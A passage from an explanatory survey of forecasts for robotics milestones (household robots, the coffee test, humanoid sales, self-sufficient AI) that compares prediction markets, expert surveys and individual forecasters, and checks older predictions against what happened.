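The October 2025 figure appeared beside the weaker question, which Anthony (2020) wrote, and Longterm Wiki preserved the March 2026 figure. The two medians were about six years apart in the second half of 2025, based on forecasts three months apart, and about four years apart in July 2026.

About two-thirds of the two-year change came from the weaker question, whose date moved 16 months later even though language models improved greatly over that year, so the change doesn't show that robots have caught up by two years. The later date may have more to do with the test than with the models. The easier Turing test refers to a prize competition that no longer takes place, and developers have little reason to prove that a model that has seen fewer than ten SAT papers can also play an old video game. Metaculus also accepts a credible statement from the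 developer, but that still depends on the developer choosing to make one.

The six-year gap also includes difficulty that isn't physical. In October 2025, the median forecast for Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was May 2029, two years later than for weakly general AI. On those figures, harder conversation alone could account for a third of the gap, though this estimate depends on how the Turing test question is worded. Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) asks about another demanding test, the one in a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor. Forecasters gave an 85% chance that AI would pass that test before 2030, while the forecast range for the long adversarial test implies only about a 54% chance by the same date.

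Adding any uncertain condition also delays a forecast, even if the new condition is no harder than the old ones. If AI has a 50% chance of passing the Turing test by 2032 and an independent 50% chance of assembling the car by then, it has only a 25% chance of doing both, so the median date for doing both must be later than 2032. Four years is therefore a poor estimate of the delay caused by physical difficulty. Success at one assembly task also would not show that a robot could cope with an unfamiliar kitchen.

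### Forecasts of particular milestones

Questions about a single physical task avoid some of these problems. Metaculus has several, including *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*, *When will a general purpose robotic manipulator be available* (2022) and *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024), which is about changing a nappy. Metaculus also has a forecast for when Tesla's humanoid will go on sale, listed beside a 2024 Metaculus question on the same subject. For the coffee test, Manifold's *In what year will a robot be created* gives a probability for each period of a few years, and the dates below are interpolated from those probabilities.

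| Milestone | Median | 25% to 75% range | Forecasters | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build with LEGO as well as a kindergartner | March 2027 | April 2025 to January 2030 | 219 | November 2025 |
| Pass the coffee test | Early 2029 | Late 2026 to late 2031 | 23 | July 2025 |
| Tesla's humanoid on sale to US consumers | May 2029 | July 2027 to June 2033 | 161 | November 2025 |
| Build a personal computer unaided | August 2030 | Not shown | 19 | June 2026 |
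| General-purpose robot arm for under $1,000 | July 2032 | Not shown | 33 | November 2025 |
| Reliable, general household robot | August 2032 | April 2029 to June 2038 | 53 | November 2025 |
| Robot for sale that safely changes a nappy | July 2041 | Not shown | 18 | November 2025 |

All of these forecasts predate GPT-6 Astra's release, and several rest on about 20 people, so one or two new forecasters could move a date noticeably. The order of the forecasts is more informative than the individual dates. Building a computer requires millimetre precision with several parts at once, which Metaculus users list as a reason for delay, but the parts are standardised and keep still. A baby moves, and a mistake could injure it. Forecasters expect robots to change a nappy 11 years after they can build a computer, which suggests that they see safety around people as a greater obstacle than precision.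 However, the nappy question also requires the robot to be on public sale, and a company might refuse to sell it long after it worked, for fear of being sued.

The Metaculus forecast for a household robot is hard to reconcile with the betting on Manifold. The Metaculus range implies about a 30% chance before 2030. A month later, in December 2025, traders put the chance at 49% in Manifold's *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*. Each site has its own criteria for "reliable" and "general", and both words are open to interpretation. Readers could disagree, for example, about whether a robot qualifies if it does most chores in most homes after a week of corrections.

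Opinion has also moved in opposite directions on different milestones:

| Milestone | Earlier forecast | Later forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable household robot before 2030 | 67% (January 2025) | 49% (December 2025) |
| Coffee test before 2029 | 56% (November 2025) | 73% (May 2026) |
| Robot under $20,000 that learns tasks from video, before 2030 | 42% (November 2025) | 74% (July 2026) |

The first two rows come from Manifold traders, and the third from Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*. The periods overlap only slightly, so the difference may only reflect a change of mood in 2026. But a developer can pass the coffee test with one good demonstration, and the third milestone depends heavily on price. Neither requires a robot that can do housework unsupervised. Forecasters cite Chinese mass production and the many robots that already cost less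 than $20,000, but note that complex tasks still need a person to steer the robot during training.

Robots may also sell in large numbers before they are reliable. The October 2025 forecast in Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) was that 3.47 million humanoids for domestic tasks would be sold before 2031, more than a year ahead of the median date for a reliable general household robot. 1X has already sold its humanoid to households with remote operators as backup, so sales figures will be a poor guide to what robots can do unaided.

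Epoch AI's view of the technology in 2026 fits the later household date. It identifies transfer to new objects, homes and tasks as the main bottleneck, since most demonstrations show robots trained for specific tasks in specific settings. Robots are also typically three to ten times slower than people, but Epoch AI is less worried about speed because a household robot can work while everyone is out.

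### Surveys of experts

AI Impacts, the research group that runs the largest surveys of AI researchers, surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023. Wiring a new house was one of the few tasks they put more than ten years away. Their median forecast for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, including physical tasks, was 2047. When AI Impacts asked about every occupation instead, the median was 2116. The two questions describe almost the same situation, so the 69-year difference suggests that the respondents had no settled view.

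*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes an expert survey from 2020 and 2021 in which the average prediction was that machines could take over 47% of the time spent washing dishes within ten years. According to the post, this figure is hard to interpret. It could mean that a machine washes half the dishes perfectly, or that it washes all of them but leaves someone to load the racks and scrub the pans, as existing dishwashers arguably do. The post also cites Adam Jonas, a Morgan Stanley analyst known for optimism about robots, who expected a general-purpose household humanoid to take "about another decade" of progress in both hardware and AI.

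LEAP is the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. Its questions about the physical world have included the spread of autonomous vehicles, as *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The single median year that newspapers quote therefore leaves out most of what the panel reported. Gunz's "expert median" of 2034 for the three-home coffee test deserves even more caution, because his article doesn't name the survey.

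### Cotra and Lee on self-sufficient AI

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee forecast when AI will become self-sufficient and explain their reasons. Cotra works at METR, which measures AI capabilities, and Lee is a journalist who covers AI and driverless cars. By "self-sufficient AI" they mean AI systems and robots that could run the mines, power plants and chip factories they depend on, and keep growing in number, if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, with a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

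Cotra thinks software limits robots more than hardware does. Factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year, so better software could run on a large and growing number of them. Lee disagrees, because robot hands lack the touch sensors and fine control of human hands. Lee also thinks today's robots are too fragile, and that even a very intelligent robot isn't worth buying if it needs a new elbow motor every week.

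Lee's favourite example is Starship's delivery robots, which use very little intelligence. They are boxes on wheels that carry lunch along pavements at four miles an hour. They worked well when he wrote about them six years earlier, and he expected to see them everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots are still far from common. Lee suspects that repairs, human labour and thin margins slowed their spread.

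The two disagree less about manufacturing than their dates suggest. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots. If factories make 10,000 robots this year and double production every year, then after n years they will have made

10,000 × (2ⁿ − 1) robots,

which reaches 100 million after about 13 years and a billion after about 17. Both are within Lee's range. Ten years of doubling gives about 10 million robots, which may be enough for Cotra, who speaks of "millions of bodies". The main disagreement is over whether this process has begun, since Lee doesn't think today's humanoids are good enough to count as the prototype.

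They also disagree about unwritten knowledge. Lee points out that thousands of people in Taiwan's chip factories know things that no manual contains, such as which setting stops a particular machine from failing. Cotra expects developers to train AI on such jobs because it would be profitable. She also expects future systems to learn new work quickly by reading, experimenting and doing it badly at first, which depends on the carry-over hypothesis being true.

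Both accept an intermediate stage in which AI makes the decisions and people with cameras and earpieces do the physical work. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace those people. This forecast matches the division-of-labour hypothesis, except that humans take the place of the narrow systems.

Lee said he would shorten his timeline if the number of humanoids rose quickly while their cost and repair needs fell, even if their hands stayed poor. Cotra said she would lengthen hers if general-purpose robot software stagnated. She also wants someone to count how many people the AI supply chain still needs each year.

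### Levine and Brooks

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, is more optimistic about household robots than the Metaculus forecasters. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, his median estimate was about five years for a robot that could run a household by itself. He expects robots to become useful at a few jobs first, then improve from experience and corrections on the job. This is close to Goldberg's plan for collecting data, but Levine, whose company depends on the approach, expects it to succeed much sooner.

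Rodney Brooks, who argued in the 1990s that robots should do without symbolic world models, is one of the best-known sceptics. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions, and he has scored them every New Year's Day since. He predicted that no laboratory would demonstrate, before 2026, a robot that could get around almost any American home, and that no affordable product would do so before 2035. He expected dexterous hands to become widely available in 2030 or later.

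Figure's tests in 30 homes roughly fit the first of these dates, although they don't show that its robot could handle stairs and clutter almost anywhere. But a "no earlier than" prediction fails only if something happens before the stated date, so a forecaster who picks distant dates will usually look right. Brooks's record is therefore better evidence that progress has rarely been surprisingly fast than that his dates are the most likely ones.

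The evidence against his emphasis on touch is more direct. Benjie Holson assumed that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter, two events in his Robot Olympics, would require force sensing. When he visited Physical Intelligence, he learned that its robots did both using only cameras, he told Scientific American. Holson had designed the events to go beyond what robots could then do, which IEEE Spectrum describes as copying 10- to 30-second activities that a person had demonstrated hundreds of times. Fewer tasks may need touch than experts think, though two examples don't show that robots can do every task without it.

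### Whether advanced AI will speed up robotics

Some robot forecasts depend mostly on forecasts about AI. Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, give a 75% chance that robots will build a habitable house without human help by the end of 2033, and a 60% chance that factories will have made a billion general-purpose robots by the end of 2035. They expect AI to take over most intellectual work first, with an 85% chance that it can do nearly all computer-aided design by the end of 2030. AI would then do the science and engineering needed to develop the robots.

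Cotra's date also assumes large gains in general AI, while Bank of America's projection of 3 billion humanoids by 2060 relies on more ordinary trends. Fortune (2026) lists an ageing population, committed investment and falling costs as the main reasons to believe the projection. Starting from 10,000 robots in 2026, and ignoring those that wear out, production would have to grow about 3.5-fold every year to reach a billion by 2035, but only about 40% a year to reach 3 billion by 2060.

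People can hold the same views about robots and still give very different dates. If A is the arrival of AI that can do most engineering, and R is a reliable household robot by some year, then

P(R) = P(A) × P(R given A) + (1 − P(A)) × P(R without A).

Suppose two forecasters both give reliable robots a 70% chance if general AI arrives and a 15% chance if it doesn't. If one thinks general AI is 60% likely, their overall forecast for robots is 48%. If the other thinks it is 10% likely, theirs is about 21%. These forecasts differ only because the two disagree about how likely general AI is, so no robotics experiment would bring them together. It would help if surveys asked for separate robot forecasts with and without general AI. METR (2025) tried conditional questions in a small pilot, asking eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters to predict social effects under several scenarios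 of faster AI research.

How much AI could speed up robotics depends on how much of the work it can do. If a fraction f of a project's time goes to work that AI makes s times faster, and nothing else changes, then

new time = old time × (1 − f + f/s).

If AI does 40% of a ten-year project ten times faster, the project still takes 6.4 years, and it would take six years even if the AI were infinitely fast. Anthropic's robot-dog experiment is a small example of this limit, because Opus 4.7 greatly sped up the programming but still couldn't fetch the ball. Better software could reduce the number of failed designs, but it doesn't automatically shorten factory construction, wear tests or safety trials.

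Other experts think progress depends on inputs that robotics will have to produce for itself. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* says the pace will depend on high-quality training data and on combining general models with simulation and an understanding of the physical world. GESDA's *Robotics and embodied intelligence* argues that central scientific questions remain open despite recent progress, such as how a machine could keep learning throughout its life as a child does. If they are right, a sudden jump in robot ability is less likely, though neither rules out help from AI.

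If AI speeds up robotics, the robots themselves need not be generally intelligent. A general model could design a better robot hand, write a simulator and train a small controller that then runs without it. In Anthropic's tests, language models have already trained working controllers for simple simulated robots. General AI might therefore be needed to develop reliable robots quickly, but not to run them.

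### Forecasts that have come due

Some older predictions are almost too vague to score. A large majority of the experts in Pew Research Center's *Predictions for the State of AI and Robotics in 2025* expected "major advances" in robotics and AI within a decade. They were right, but almost any outcome would have fit that prediction.

In 2016, AI Impacts asked researchers better questions, about when AI would be able to do specific tasks. They expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee in about six years, and to assemble any LEGO set from its instructions in about eight. They expected AI to take about 34 years to match the best students in the Putnam competition, a university mathematics exam. In late 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, compared with 90 for the top student.

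| Forecast | Expected date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Universal household robots (Moravec) | 2000 to 2010 | Still unreliable in 2026 |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee (AI researchers, 2016) | About 2022 | Late |
| Assemble any LEGO set (AI researchers, 2016) | About 2025 | Late |
| Match the best Putnam students (AI researchers, 2016) | About 2050 | 2025 |
| Over a million Tesla robotaxis (Musk, 2019) | 2020 | Late |
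| Driverless taxis that go anywhere within part of a major US city (Brooks, 2018) | 2032 or later | 2024, by Waymo in San Francisco |

The same group of researchers was too optimistic about hands and far too pessimistic about mathematics, which is what one would expect if the two have separate bottlenecks. It is only a handful of tasks, though, and the researchers made these forecasts before anyone had built a robot policy on a general model. Brooks's taxi prediction shows that physical forecasts can also be too late. (He has often pointed to the cars' remote staff, so he may not regard it as a clear miss.)

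Forecasters have continued to underestimate text-based AI. In late 2025, the LEAP panel's median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached it soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. That score meant solving only five of the 15 problems, and earlier models had together already solved three of the 15, so the jump was smaller than it looks. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared a wider set of forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had been the most pessimistic, AI experts somewhat less so, and company leaders slightly too optimistic.

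In December 2024, the forecast on Metaculus' *When will there be machine-kindergartner parity in LEGO construction?* was September 2026. Eleven months later it had slipped to March 2027, while language models were beating expectations. It would therefore be risky to move every robot forecast earlier because of language models' record.
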